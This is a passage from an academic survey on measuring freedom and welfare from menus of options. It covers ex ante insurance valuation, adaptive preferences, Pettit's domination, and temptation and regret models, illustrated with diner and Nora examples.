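If the government makes insurance cheaper and pays for this by charging people who go without it, money moves from the uninsured to the insured. This transfer does not affect market surplus, but people would want it in advance if money matters more to them in the states where they would buy cover. Hendren therefore adds to market surplus the size of the transfer multiplied by the percentage difference in the marginal utility of income between the two groups. He estimates this difference from the demand curve and a measure of risk aversion, reasoning that people who will pay a lot for cover probably expect large bills and will have less left to spend.

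He applied the method to subsidised health insurance in Massachusetts in 2011, for adults with incomes of about $16,000. When half of them have cover, the next person to buy is willing to pay $1,232 for cover that costs $1,438, so expanding the market reduces the surplus. The extra term adds $291, which raises the benefit to $1,523 and makes the expansion worthwhile.

| | Market surplus | Ex ante welfare |
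|---|---|---|
| Best price of cover | $1,581 | $1,117 |
| Share who buy at that price | 41% | 54% |
| Gain per person at that price, compared with no insurance | $182 | $339 |
| Gain per person if everyone must have cover, compared with no insurance | −$45 | $169 |
| Benefit of $1 of extra subsidy when 30% have cover | $1.28 | $1.79 |

Compulsory cover is therefore harmful by one measure and beneficial by the other, but it is worse than the best price by both. Hendren compares the last row with tax credits for people on low incomes, which give $0.90 to $1.30 of benefit per dollar. By the ex ante measure, subsidies to bring in more people look clearly better than tax credits until most people have cover. When 90% have it, an extra dollar of subsidy gives only about $0.80 of benefit by either measure.

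The size of these effects depends on how much people dislike risk. Hendren's main figures use a relative risk aversion of about 8, which is high. With a risk aversion of 3, the best price is $1,351 and compulsory cover is worth only $34 per person. Compulsory cover has a positive value as long as risk aversion is above 1.7, so the change of sign is less sensitive to this assumption than the amount is.

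The method also assumes that the insured and uninsured have similar incomes and dislike risk equally. Hendren tested these assumptions in a simulated market. If the people who most want cover are richer, the best share to insure falls from 54% to 44%, and if they are poorer it rises to 65%. If risk aversion varies between people about as much as in earlier estimates, the best share is 46%. Researchers could use consumption data to correct for differences in income, but differences in risk aversion are harder to correct for.

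Einav and Finkelstein accept this as an important observation that can greatly change the assessment of a policy, though it leaves the estimated demand and costs unchanged. They also report a related argument by Casey Rothschild. If we judge from behind a veil of ignorance, where nobody knows which person she will be, those at high risk deserve more weight because they have less to spend, which favours larger subsidies.

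It is less clear how far back the ex ante moment should lie. Hendren assumes that the risks each person faced before she learned anything match the spread of outcomes in the population. Ex ante welfare then equals the average of everyone's realised utility. Someone who becomes ill at forty could have bought cover earlier, but someone born with the illness never had that chance. One may still think that others should help to pay for her treatment, but the reason has to be fairness or her greater need.

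The moment at which surplus is measured also affects whether governments should offer a menu of insurance plans. In *Choice in Insurance Markets* (2021), Hendren, Landais and Spinnewijn study whether to offer choice in unemployment insurance. Swedish workers get a basic flat benefit and can buy a supplement that replaces 80% of their earnings up to a cap, whereas American workers have no choice of cover. Choice is worth more when people differ widely in how much they value extra cover, and less when the people who buy it cost more to insure. Hendren and colleagues find that choice can be worth offering even though riskier workers are much more likely to buy the supplement, provided the government subsidises it heavily. They use the traditional surplus, so their estimates leave out the value of insuring workers against what they have already learned about their prospects by the time they choose.

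*The Risk Protection Value of Moral Hazard* (Acquatella and Marone 2025) makes a similar argument about medical care. Insured people use more care than uninsured people, and economists usually count much of the extra care as waste because the patients would not have bought it at full price. Acquatella and Marone argue that a patient's demand once she is ill is not enough to determine what the care was worth to her beforehand.

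They give the example of someone with an income of $100,000 and a 0.1% chance of cancer. She might gladly give up $1,000 while healthy to have about $1 million if she falls ill, and would then buy immunotherapy for $500,000. Without that money, she has to settle for chemotherapy at $50,000. She chooses chemotherapy only because she cannot move money from the likely state to the unlikely one, but an economist who saw her choice might infer that immunotherapy was worth less to her than it cost.

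Using existing estimates of preferences, Acquatella and Marone simulate a population with full insurance. People's freedom to change how much care they use accounts for about 10% of the welfare gain from insurance, while the cost of excessive care takes away about 5%. Among people whose incomes are low relative to their possible medical costs, the figures are 50% and 2%.

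## Which possible preferences should count

Expected indirect utility requires a list of the preferences a person might have and a probability for each, while guaranteed dominance and the worst-case value require only the list. An economist who values insurance ex ante can draw up a list of states from an insurer's records of how often people fall ill, but there are no such records for possible preferences. The diner's list consisted of a preference for steak and a preference for chicken. Without the preference for chicken, the steakhouse would have tied with the restaurant that serves both.

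### Giving up chicken

Suppose the steakhouse is the only restaurant in the diner's village. She expects to want steak on 90% of nights and chicken on 10%, so {steak} has an expected indirect utility of 0.9. This would rise to 1 if the owner added chicken to the menu, or if the diner trained herself never to want chicken again. The training would not let her order anything new, yet by this measure it would improve her opportunities as much as adding chicken would.

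In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin treated freedom as the absence of obstacles to what a person wants to do. He withdrew that definition when he republished the lecture in 1969, because it implied that a person could become freer by giving up the desires she could not satisfy, and that a tyrant could free his subjects by conditioning them to want no more than he allowed. Berlin concluded that freedom depends on which options are open to a person, whether or not she wants to take them.

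Four claims produce the difficulty:

- A set gives a person more freedom if it better serves the preferences she has or may come to have.
- Her preferences can change while the set stays the same.
- If they move towards what the set already contains, the set serves them better.
- A change in her preferences alone does not make her freer.

The four claims cannot all be true. It is hard to deny that preferences change, and the diner's arithmetic shows that a change in her preferences can make the same menu serve her better. Berlin therefore gave up the idea that freedom consists in serving preferences. The Stoics kept that idea and accepted that people can become freer by changing what they want. Epictetus, who had been a slave, taught that someone who wants only what lies within her power is free because she can never be thwarted.

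The Stoics have a point about well-being, since a diner who no longer wants chicken will never be disappointed at the steakhouse. The rise from 0.9 to 1 is therefore a fair forecast of how well her evenings will go, but it is not a credible measure of her freedom. Even the forecast is doubtful when people adapt under pressure, because those who have long had little may learn to want less. *A neglected topos in behavioural normative economics* (Dold and Lewis, 2023) explains that Sen regards the unthinking adoption of prevailing norms as a major obstacle to genuine choice.

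Because Arrow's measure averages over several preferences, it avoids the simplest form of the objection. If the diner wants steak tonight, {steak} is still worth 0.9 ex ante, because the average includes the nights when she would want chicken. Only a lasting change in her tastes, one that alters the probabilities, changes this value. Such a change can also lower the value of a set, even when it broadens her tastes. If she discovers lobster and comes to want it on half of all nights, {steak} falls to 0.45 and {steak, chicken} to 0.5.

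Testing a menu against every possible preference still lets a diner change its evaluation by training herself out of wanting chicken. The worst-case value of {steak} is 0 as long as there is any chance she will want chicken, and 1 once there is none. Guaranteed dominance ranks a longer menu that includes chicken strictly above the steakhouse's before she trains herself, and ranks them equal afterwards. For these results to stay the same, a preference for chicken must remain on the list of possible preferences after she has lost the taste, so the list must not depend on her own psychology.

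One can protect the average in the same way, for example by fixing the weight on chicken at the share of villagers who want it. Someone then has to justify that weight on moral grounds, as with Ann's right to criticise her government. So the adaptation argument supports setting the list of preferences from outside, whether one guarantees or averages. But an outsider can more easily defend including a preference on the list than giving it an exact weight.

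### Who supplies the list

For someone planning her own life, the most natural list of possible preferences contains those she may come to have. Her choices between menus reveal a good deal about this list, and an option that serves one of the preferences on it may well benefit her. The diner can shorten the list by training herself out of some of these preferences.

Nehring and Puppe widen the set of preferences that count by separating possible preferences from probable ones. A preference can be possible even if the person assigns it zero probability, for instance because she could choose to have it. The diner who trained herself out of wanting chicken could perhaps train herself back, and if so, her preference for chicken still counts. This covers people who changed their own preferences and can reverse the change, but not someone whose upbringing has made criticism of the government unthinkable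 to her, the case that worried Berlin most.

In 1982, Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proposed using reasonable preferences instead. They called a choice significant if the person chooses reasonably but could also reasonably have preferred something else. Jill's choice of engineering is significant if someone in her position could reasonably have preferred teaching, even if Jill herself certainly would not have. Choosing a good hospital over one that is worse in every respect is not significant, because no reasonable patient would prefer the worse one. Pattanaik and Xu's *On Preference and Freedom* (1998) also ranks sets using the preferences that a reasonable person might have.

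Puppe and Xu mention in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings* that the list of preferences that count could instead describe one person's different selves, or contain the actual preferences of everyone in her society. An analyst can survey a society's preferences without judging whether anyone is reasonable. But a tyrant who conditions the whole population shortens everyone's list, and the first person to want something new is not counted as freer for being able to have it.

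The broadest list contains every preference. Guaranteed dominance then reduces to set inclusion, so nobody can raise her standing by adapting her preferences, and nobody has to judge which tastes are sensible. But every extra option, even a rotten apple, counts as enlarging a person's opportunities. Nehring and Puppe point out that such a ranking leaves no room for any preference the person is committed to.

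| Preferences on the list | After the diner loses her taste for chicken, is {steak} as good as {steak, chicken}? | Does a rotten apple add to a good one? | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those she may come to have | Yes | No | A forecast of her tastes |
| Those she could have, including by choice | Only if she cannot recover the taste | No | A view of how far she could change |
| Those of everyone in her society | Only if everyone else loses it too | Only if someone prefers it | A survey |
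| Those of any reasonable person | No | No | A standard of reasonableness |
| All | No | Yes | Nothing |

A list of reasonable preferences gives the most sensible answers in the table, but somebody has to decide which preferences are reasonable. Sugden made a similar complaint about Sen's capability approach. Sen links well-being to what people have reason to value, and Sugden feared that society or theorists would then decide what is best for people and restrict their liberty. *Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach* (2011) replies that the complaint succeeds only against a narrow reading of the approach, and that Sen also criticises this reading for leaving too little room for liberty. Sugden had cited Nussbaum as evidence, but she follows John Stuart Mill in letting people act on any desires that do not lead them to harm others.

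The complaint is stronger against some uses of a list than others. When an evaluator asks whether a town offers more than its neighbour, leaving an eccentric taste off the list stops nobody from indulging it. But if the council uses the same evaluation to decide which clubs and bus routes to fund, people with that taste lose something.

### Slow trains and an express

People who agree on which preferences are reasonable still need a way to compare two sets when neither dominates the other. Puppe and Xu study a rule that combines the two sets and favours whichever contributes more essential options to the combined set. They call an option essential if removing it from a set reduces the freedom that the set offers. When freedom is judged by a list of reasonable preferences, an option is essential if at least one preference on the list ranks it first in the set.

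Suppose the options are an express train, three slower and more expensive trains on the same line, a car and a bicycle. Every reasonable traveller prefers the express to each of the slower trains, but may otherwise rank the options in any order.

| Sets compared | Essential options each contributes | Set with more freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Three slow trains; car and bicycle | 3 and 2 | Three slow trains |
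| Car and bicycle; express | 2 and 1 | Car and bicycle |
| Express; three slow trains | 1 and 0 | Express |

The ranking is cyclic because the slow trains count as three when the express is absent and as zero when it is present. Puppe and Xu conclude that the rule gives a consistent ranking only in very restricted circumstances, and that a measure of freedom needs more information, such as how much the options differ. Guaranteed dominance avoids the cycle by ranking only the last pair.

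One of Pattanaik and Xu's rules counts options before the sets are combined. An option counts if some reasonable preference ranks it first in its own set, unless every reasonable preference ranks something in the other set above it. This rule gives the same circle for the trains, but it can disagree with Puppe and Xu's rule. In an example of Puppe and Xu's, one set has three options and the other has two, and each option is best in its own set under some preference. Pattanaik and Xu's rule counts all five options and ranks the larger set higher, 3 to 2. In the combined set, two of the larger set's options are never best, so Puppe and Xu's rule ranks the smaller set higher, 2 to 1.

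### The mixed grill

An evaluator who sees only how someone ranks sets may want to know what kind of list of possible preferences lies behind the ranking. It may list the tastes she thinks she might turn out to have, or the preferences that anyone could reasonably have. Nehring and Puppe suggest that the two kinds of list differ in how they treat compromises. If it is reasonable to prefer steak to chicken, and reasonable to prefer chicken to steak, then it should also be reasonable to be indifferent. But a diner who is unsure of her tastes might know that she will never be indifferent.

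A list of preferences is called closed under compromise if one can assign each preference a utility function such that every weighted average of two of these functions also represents a preference on the list. Suppose the restaurant offers a mixed grill that is as good as steak on a steak night and as good as chicken on a chicken night.

| Dish | Steak night | Chicken night | Halfway between the two |
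|---|---|---|---|
| Steak | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chicken | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mixed grill | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the diner has only the two kinds of night, the mixed grill adds nothing to a menu with steak and chicken, because she can always order the dish she wants. The grill does add something if her list also includes the halfway preference, since with that preference she likes it better than either dish alone. This holds whatever the numbers in the table, because any weighted average of the two preferences puts the grill strictly first.

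Nehring and Puppe turn this into a condition on the ranking of sets. If a person could leave out either of two options without loss, she must be able to leave out both without loss, unless the two are equally good under every preference on the list. The diner with two kinds of night violates this condition. She could drop the steak from the three-dish menu because the grill replaces it, or drop the grill because the steak replaces it, but dropping both would leave her with chicken on a steak night. Nehring and Puppe prove that a ranking satisfying Kreps's two conditions can come from a list closed under compromise exactly when it also meets this condition.

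A violation of the condition shows that the person's list is not closed under compromise, so the list is probably a forecast of her moods. Meeting the condition shows much less, because Nehring and Puppe also prove that any list without ties meets it. Without the grill, the diner ranks {steak}, {chicken} and {steak, chicken} the same way whether or not indifference is on her list. An evaluator who wants to know why she values the longer menu may still have to ask her.

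### Whatever a person might want and would pay for

Sugden helped to propose the use of reasonable preferences, but later tried to do without a standard of reasonableness. Consumer sovereignty is the idea that the economy should give consumers what they want, and *The opportunity criterion* (Sugden 2004) reformulates it without assuming that preferences are coherent. In this version, whenever people face a choice, they should be able to satisfy whatever preferences they want to act on at that moment, as long as they are willing to pay the cost.

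Sugden (2005), in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, doubts that most people have the stable preferences on which economists usually rely. He reports that people who face the same choice between two options twice within a few minutes choose differently about a quarter of the time. He also describes an experiment in which Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec played people an annoying noise. They asked each person whether she would hear it again for a sum made from the first three digits of her social security number, and then how much she would need to be paid. People whose numbers were above the median demanded 60% more than the others.

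Sugden thinks opportunities matter even if preferences depend on arbitrary details of the situation, in which case there may be no list of the ones a person "really" has. He imagines going into a shop for a newspaper on a hot day and seeing a cabinet of cold, sweet drinks. He is thirsty but dislikes sweet drinks, hesitates, and buys one. He would not have bought it if the shopkeeper had put the drinks on a lower shelf. His wish for the drink is arbitrary, and he may even know it, but on reflection he still values being able to act on such wishes.

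A critic could object that merely wanting something is no reason to have it. Sugden replies that his approach is contractarian. He looks for proposals that each citizen could accept from her own point of view, and does not try to show what is good from an impartial one. For him, it is enough if many people value being able to satisfy their desires as they arise and this value can be stated coherently.

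In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden compares the citizen to a thirty-year-old choosing a pension. This person does not know whether at seventy she will want to travel the world, pay for care, help her children buy a home or leave her money to stray dogs. She can still see that a larger pension would be better for her, and a financial adviser can tell her so without judging what matters in her life.

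The diner's self-training does not affect whether the criterion is met, because Sugden defines opportunities independently of actual preferences. A village in which nobody wants chicken will probably have no chicken restaurant, but it can still satisfy the criterion if a villager who came to want chicken could get it by paying the cost of supplying it. Sugden's 2004 paper models an economy in which traders compete for profits by dealing with consumers whose preferences need not be coherent, and finds that competition leads to an outcome that meets the criterion. Because people must pay for what they want, someone with little money has few opportunities in such an economy, so one also needs a separate view about how much each person should have.

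### Sugden's critics

Christian Schubert objected that people care about which preferences they will come to have, not only about satisfying them. They may want to develop themselves and may restrict their future choices to do so. He proposed judging institutions by whether they let people try out and learn new preferences.

In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden replies that his criterion does not stop people from developing themselves. He describes a responsible agent who regards her future preferences as her own even if she does not know what they will be. She can cultivate new tastes in the meantime and deliberate when the time comes, so accepting her future preferences only means leaving future decisions to her future self. He also compares a well-stocked supermarket with a shop that sells a few exotic products its customers have never tried, and argues that most people doing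 their weekly shopping care more about getting what they want than about learning to want something new.

Sugden accepts that some people want others to hold them to a decision, for example to resist an addiction, and that his criterion may need amending for them. He considers such cases exceptional. Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, replies that people often restrict themselves, and that the responsible agent therefore describes most of us poorly.

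Dold and Lewis object that Sugden considers only the opportunity set and neglects how people come to want what they choose. They use Sen's distinction between the opportunity aspect of freedom, which concerns what a person can achieve, and the process aspect, which concerns her control over the choice. To control her choices, she must be able to reflect on her changing preferences, imagine what she could do with her opportunities and judge how this would fit her wider goals.

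This objection also bears on the adaptation argument, because under Sugden's criterion conditioning cannot raise a person's opportunities but does not lower them either. If advertisers persuade the whole village that chicken is disgusting, and a villager could still buy it, her opportunities are unchanged by this criterion. Dold and Lewis would say that she has lost something if the advertisers bypassed her judgement.

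Sugden values being able to buy the cold drink even though the position of the shelf decided the choice, whereas Dold and Lewis argue that someone who acts without at least minimal scrutiny hardly enjoys process freedom, even if she is satisfied with what she chose. They think a contractarian should care, because people who know that context sways their preferences may want protection for their ability to reflect. *Taking psychology seriously* draws a similar conclusion from self-determination theory, a psychological account of motivation, and treats Sugden's criterion as a step in the right direction that does not go far enough.

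Sugden had addressed the general point before Dold and Lewis wrote, in his response to the six comments. He maintained that, for the citizens and public bodies he is advising, opportunity comes before particular ingredients of well-being such as health or a sense of agency. The pension adviser does not ask whether her client will feel in control at seventy. That is a fair account of an adviser's job, but a school, unlike a pension fund, shapes which preferences its pupils will have and how well they can examine them. A citizen assessing schools therefore cannot leave the question of agency for later.

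Fumagalli raises a dilemma about the list of possible preferences. If an extra option has value because the person might want it, one must say which wants are possible in the relevant circumstances. Fumagalli notes that Sugden conceded in 1998 that this seems to require contestable ideas of what is "normal", "reasonable" or "natural". If instead an option has value whatever anyone might want, it is hard to explain what a person gains from an option that satisfies no preference she will ever have.

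Sugden's later work comes closer to accepting an almost unlimited list of possible preferences. On this view, one set offers more opportunity than another if it contains everything in the other and something else that the person might conceivably want. As Fumagalli points out, this compares two sets only when one contains the other. It works for pensions, since a larger pension can buy whatever a smaller one can. It doesn't help a council choose between a new bus line and a clinic, since neither offers everything the other does.

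### Other people's preferences

The discussion so far has varied the preferences of the person who chooses. The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that Berlin should have varied other people's preferences too. Berlin saw that a prisoner does not become free by coming to like his cell. Pettit adds that the prisoner does not become free by charming the guard into leaving the door open either. In both cases the prisoner has adapted to someone else's power over him without removing it. For Pettit, a person chooses freely between options only if each is open to her whatever she prefers and whatever others want her to choose.

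Pettit's best-known illustration is Nora, in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. The law gives her husband Torvald power over her, but he dotes on her and lets her do nearly everything she likes. On Berlin's view she is largely free because few options are closed to her, but Pettit thinks she is not, because she has those options only as long as Torvald is willing. Pettit calls this domination, and sees freedom as its absence.

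Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer agree that a person's own desires are irrelevant to how free she is, but they weight her options by how likely others are to leave them open. Nora's powerful husband, Torvald, then reduces her freedom to the extent that he is likely to interfere. Carter and Kramer can deny that flattering him would make her freer, even though it makes interference less likely, on the ground that a person's freedom lies in the combinations of actions open to her. Suppose Nora may want to travel and may or may not flatter Torvald, and that he leaves each combination open with the following probabilities.

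| | Travel | Stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| Flatter Torvald | 0.99 | 1 |
| Do not flatter him | 0.4 | 1 |

In a simple version of the measure that weights the four combinations equally, Nora scores 3.39 out of 4. If she starts flattering Torvald, her score doesn't change, because the table already covers both ways of behaving. She scores about 0.6 short of 4 because she can hardly travel without flattering him. Domination reduces her freedom even in years when he never refuses her anything.

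Her score does rise if Torvald himself becomes more lenient. If the chance in the lower left cell goes from 0.4 to 0.9, the total becomes 3.89. Pettit would say that she still depends on his goodwill, whereas Carter and Kramer would say that she can now do more. Kramer's example is a gentle giant who is strong enough to subjugate his neighbours but has no wish to, and keeps to himself. Kramer sees no reason to call the neighbours unfree if there is practically no chance that the giant will interfere.

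Much of Pettit's case survives if one distinguishes between the reasons interference is unlikely. A neighbour who relies on the giant's temper has no remedy if it changes, while one who relies on a strong wall or a court does. But an accurate probability of interference would already reflect the risk of the giant's temper changing. If that probability is still negligible, the remaining objection concerns the neighbours' standing towards him, and it is less clear that a measure of their options should include their standing.

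### When nobody is free

Pettit's condition becomes impossible to meet if "whatever others want" has no limits, because enough people acting together can stop anyone from doing almost anything. Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson, and later Thomas Simpson, raised this difficulty. A court protects Nora from Torvald only while judges, police officers and most of the public are willing to support it. If every possible combination of wills counts, some combination closes each of her options, and she is no freer under the best constitution than under Torvald's power.

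The table shows whether Nora can travel under three arrangements, depending on who wants to stop her. In all three, Torvald would use any power he had.

| Who wants to stop her | Torvald has legal control | Law protects her, and police answer to courts | Law protects her, and police answer to nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Torvald alone | No | Yes | Yes |
| The police chief alone | Yes | Yes | No |
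| Most of the country | No | No | No |

If she is free only when every row contains a "yes", she is unfree under all three arrangements. The worst-case value of her set doesn't distinguish them either, since it is equally low in each column. Guaranteed dominance does, because protection by accountable police is at least as good as either alternative in every row and strictly better in one. One can therefore keep Pettit's demand as a comparison, so that an arrangement is better if it protects her against more of the preferences others might have, without claiming that any arrangement protects her against all of them.

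Pettit limits the condition in two ways. First, he denies that people dominate Nora merely because they could come together, and most of the country would have to organise before it could act against her as a group. Second, he requires only enough protection for her to look others in the eye without fear or deference. Both limits remove the bottom row of the table, so Nora counts as free when the police answer to the courts. The boundary is not sharp, however, because the time needed to organise can range from an afternoon for a mob to years for a lawful majority.

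Others look for a position between counting all wills and counting only the likely ones. Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees analyze freedom by asking whether a person would succeed if she tried, which requires an assumption about other people's intentions while she tries. If we hold those intentions fixed, Nora is free to travel for as long as Torvald dotes on her, but if we let them vary without limit, she is never free.

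Christian List and Laura Valentini hold that a person is free to do something if nothing prevents her from doing it across a relevant range of circumstances. This range extends beyond her actual circumstances but does not include every conceivable one. They treat which constraints count as a separate question. Pettit excludes interference that the person controls, such as interference by a properly democratic state, while List and Valentini count every constraint, just or unjust. On their view, a fair law against speeding makes drivers less free, though it may be worth having.

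Counting only a relevant range of preferences avoids the conclusion that nobody is free, but someone must decide what is relevant, just as someone must decide which preferences are reasonable. If the cut-off is based on probability, a sufficiently gentle giant falls outside the range, so the gentle giant problem returns. If the cut-off depends on which powers people ought not to hold over one another, the giant can stay in the range, but the measure then depends on a view about justice.

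The range also does not settle every comparison. If it includes both Torvald and the police chief, dominance does not rank Torvald's control against that of police who answer to nobody. Whether Nora should accept such a force to escape her husband depends on how likely each is to interfere and how much worse it would be if they did. Carter and Kramer's probabilities therefore bear on her decision in a way that a list of possible wills cannot.

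## When a smaller set is better

Expected indirect utility and guaranteed dominance both satisfy monotonicity, so adding an option never makes a set worse under either. Yet people deliberately choose smaller sets when they delete games from their phones, ask waiters not to bring the dessert menu or pay into savings accounts they cannot open for years. Some would do so even if they expected never to choose the options they give up.

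### A cake that nobody eats

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, consider a person who chooses a menu in the morning and a dish from it at lunchtime. Her commitment utility u ranks the dishes as she would if she could fix her lunch in the morning. Her temptation utility v measures how strongly each dish attracts her at lunchtime. A menu A is worth

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

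where x and y each range over the dishes in A. She eats the dish with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the temptation utility of the most tempting dish minus that of the dish she eats.

Suppose salad has a commitment utility of 2 and a temptation utility of 0, while cake has 0 and 1.

| Menu | Dish eaten | Highest u + v | Highest v | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {salad} | salad | 2 | 0 | 2 |
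| {salad, cake} | salad | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| {cake} | cake | 1 | 1 | 0 |

She eats salad from either of the first two menus, but the presence of the cake lowers the value of the longer menu by 1. Sen's refined descriptions can record this loss, since they treat eating salad with cake available as a different outcome from eating salad without it. If the cake's temptation utility were 3, she would eat it, so the harm would come from an option she takes, and the longer menu would be worth 3 − 3 = 0, the same as cake alone.

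However, the ranking in the table could also arise if an untaken cake did no harm. Someone who eats the cake half the time, and feels no temptation otherwise, would value the longer menu at ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1. The cake would harm her only on the days she ate it. To tell her apart from someone who is harmed by an untaken cake, one has to know what each expects to do and what each then does.

Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, collected this evidence in a laboratory. Participants did a tedious attention task for pay, and the temptation was to give up some of this pay to read a sensational personal story by someone else in the room. Before the task, they ranked having no access to the story, getting the story for certain, and being free to choose. A random mechanism then implemented their rankings, so some people who wanted no access faced the choice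 anyway.

Depending on how strictly one classifies participants, 23% to 36% ranked no access first, the free choice second and the story last. Nearly all of this group predicted that they would resist, and only one of them read the story when given the choice, compared with over 20% of the other participants. Only 2.5% of participants had the ranking of people who expect to give in, for whom a free choice is no better than the story.

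These results make it unlikely that most of this group feared giving in. They are weaker evidence that resisting was unpleasant. Participants did worse at the task when they could read the story, which fits a cost of self-control, but some may have preferred not to have to make a decision while they worked.

Whether people prefer a smaller set also depends on what the options are. In *Information and Temptation* (2023), almost half of participants ranked menus as if they were tempted by information they did not want, though few later acted against their plans. Hardly any of Dean and McNeill's workers preferred a contract with fewer targets, probably because few people are tempted to do extra addition.

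Toussaert argues that a ban on smoking in public places may help even a former smoker who would never have relapsed, because she no longer has to make the effort to resist. Valuing the ban only by the relapses it prevents would miss this benefit. A proportional tax on cigarettes would not help her, because it works by changing what people buy.

### States that count against a menu

Gul and Pesendorfer assume that only the most tempting option matters. This leads to a condition called set betweenness, which says that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, the combined menu is no better than A and no worse than B. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, find the condition too restrictive. A dieter might prefer broccoli alone to broccoli with either cake or crisps, and prefer either of those menus to broccoli with both snacks, because two snacks are harder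 to resist than one.

They use a more general formula, in which some states count against a menu:

V(A) = Σ max w_i(x) − Σ max v_j(x).

The first sum runs over positive states and the second over negative ones, and each maximum is over the options in A. In a negative state, a higher maximum lowers the menu's value. Kreps's formula has no negative states, and Gul and Pesendorfer's has one positive state, with utility u + v, and one negative state, with utility v.

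The table adds crisps to the earlier example and gives them a negative state of their own.

| Dish | Positive state | Negative state: sweet craving | Negative state: salty craving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cake | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Crisps | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Salad alone is still worth 2, and salad with either cake or crisps is worth 1. The menu with all three is worth 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, less than either of the two menus it combines, so set betweenness fails.

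Dekel and colleagues had already allowed for negative states in their 2001 paper, and their uniqueness theorem identifies which states count for a menu and which count against it. A ranking fits the formula without negative states exactly when it satisfies monotonicity. Someone with both kinds of state may want flexibility about some things and protection from others.

The 2009 paper also explains why it is hard to choose the right amount of commitment. Locking up savings stops a person from overspending, but it may make it harder for her to deal with the home repairs she is also tempted to put off. People often choose more commitment than they turn out to need, or too little. Both mistakes make sense only if they were unsure how strong the temptation would be.

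### At least as good by which preference?

Guaranteed dominance becomes ambiguous when a person's later choice differs from the one she endorses beforehand. Suppose a diner sometimes craves cake in the evening and always gives in to the craving. In the morning she values salad at 2 and cake at 0, whether or not she will have a craving that evening. During a craving, she values cake at 1 and salad at 0.

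| Menu | Calm evening | Craving, by her morning judgement | Craving, by what she wants then |
|---|---|---|---|
| {salad} | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| {salad, cake} | 2 | 0 | 1 |

{salad} dominates {salad, cake} by her morning judgement, because it is equally good on a calm evening and better when she has a craving, but the longer menu dominates by what she wants at the time. The worst-case values of {salad} and {salad, cake} are 2 and 0 by her morning judgement, and 0 and 1 by what she wants at the time. Foster's definition uses her preference at the time of choice, so under it a longer menu always dominates a shorter one that it contains.

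Under Kreps's definition, menu A dominates menu B if adding B to A brings no gain. This matches a person's own ranking of menus only if she never minds an extra option. For example, someone might strictly prefer {salad} to {salad, cake}. Adding {salad} to {salad, cake} changes nothing, so the larger menu dominates the one she prefers.

One can repair guaranteed dominance by using the person's morning judgement to value what she would actually choose in each state. The comparison still makes sense, but a set no longer always dominates its subsets. The evaluator must predict her behaviour as well as her preferences, and must decide that her morning judgement is the one that counts.

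That last step is hard to justify from her choices alone. In a model the economist Robert Strotz proposed in the 1950s, a person's preferences change over time, and the welfare of each of her selves counts. Removing the cake helps the morning self and hurts the evening self, so it is never a clear gain. Gul and Pesendorfer treat her as one person with a single, stable ranking of menus, for whom removing a temptation is a clear gain. But they accept that the two models imply the same behaviour when she always gives in. The disagreement is therefore about whose welfare matters, and her menu choices do not settle it.

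### Regret and hindsight

A longer menu can also hurt someone whose judgement never changes. Sarver (2008), in *Anticipating Regret*, describes a diner who must order before she knows her mood and who later regrets any better dish that she passed up. Her regret in each state is

K × (utility of the best dish on the menu − utility of the dish she chose),

where K measures how strongly she feels it. She values a menu by the highest expected utility, net of regret, that any dish on it gives her.

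In Sarver's example, the diner has two equally likely moods. Beef is worth 4 in the first and 2 in the second, and chicken is worth 1 and 4. A menu with only beef is worth 3 on average, and a menu with only chicken is worth 2.5. If the menu has both, she orders beef and regrets it in the second mood, so the menu is worth 3 − K, where K is the strength of her regret. If K is greater than 0.5, she prefers the menu with only chicken to the menu with both, even though she likes chicken less on average.

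Rearranging Sarver's formula gives

V(A) = (1 + K) × (best average for a single dish) − K × (expected indirect utility of A).

The formula subtracts the quantity that Arrow used to measure freedom. For the menu with both dishes, it gives 3(1 + K) − 4K = 3 − K. If one menu dominates another and both have the same best dish on average, she prefers the dominated one or is indifferent.

If feelings count, having chicken on the menu harms her even though she never orders it. Without it, she would eat the same beef in the same mood and feel better. The chicken would do no harm if she could order after learning her mood, because the longer menu would then be worth 4 and she would have nothing to regret. It would also do no harm if beef were at least as good as chicken in both moods. A tempting dish, by contrast, can harm her even if she never thinks it the better choice. One might object that she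 could equally regret having picked a restaurant without chicken. Sarver replies that his model is consistent with this and describes only the additional regret that comes from choosing within the menu.

*Scrutiny and Conservatism*, a paper from August 2026, applies a similar formula to people whom others judge with hindsight. Its example is a physician who sees a diagnostic report before choosing a treatment. Before the report, the patient is equally likely to be type 1 or type 2. A favourable report raises the probability of type 1 to 0.6, and an unfavourable report lowers it to 0.4. The two reports are equally likely.

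| Treatment | Patient is type 1 | Patient is type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 10 | 1 |
| Standard | 5 | 6 |
| Experimental | 14 | −2.5 |

With only the first two treatments, she uses the established one after a favourable report and the standard one otherwise, for an average of 6. A critic who knows the patient's type could achieve an average of 8, so the menu is worth 6 − 2K to her. Adding the experimental treatment raises her average to 6.5, because she uses it after favourable reports. But it also raises the critic's average to 10, so the menu is now worth 6.5 − 3.5K. If K is greater than 1/3, she would rather not have the experimental treatment available.

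Here an option can count against the physician even when it would have improved her decisions. Without it, the patient gets 6 on average instead of 6.5. The option harms the physician through the way others judge her, so it may be better to change the liability rules than to remove the option. But a rule that protects doctors who follow a guideline may replace excessive testing with excessive standardisation.

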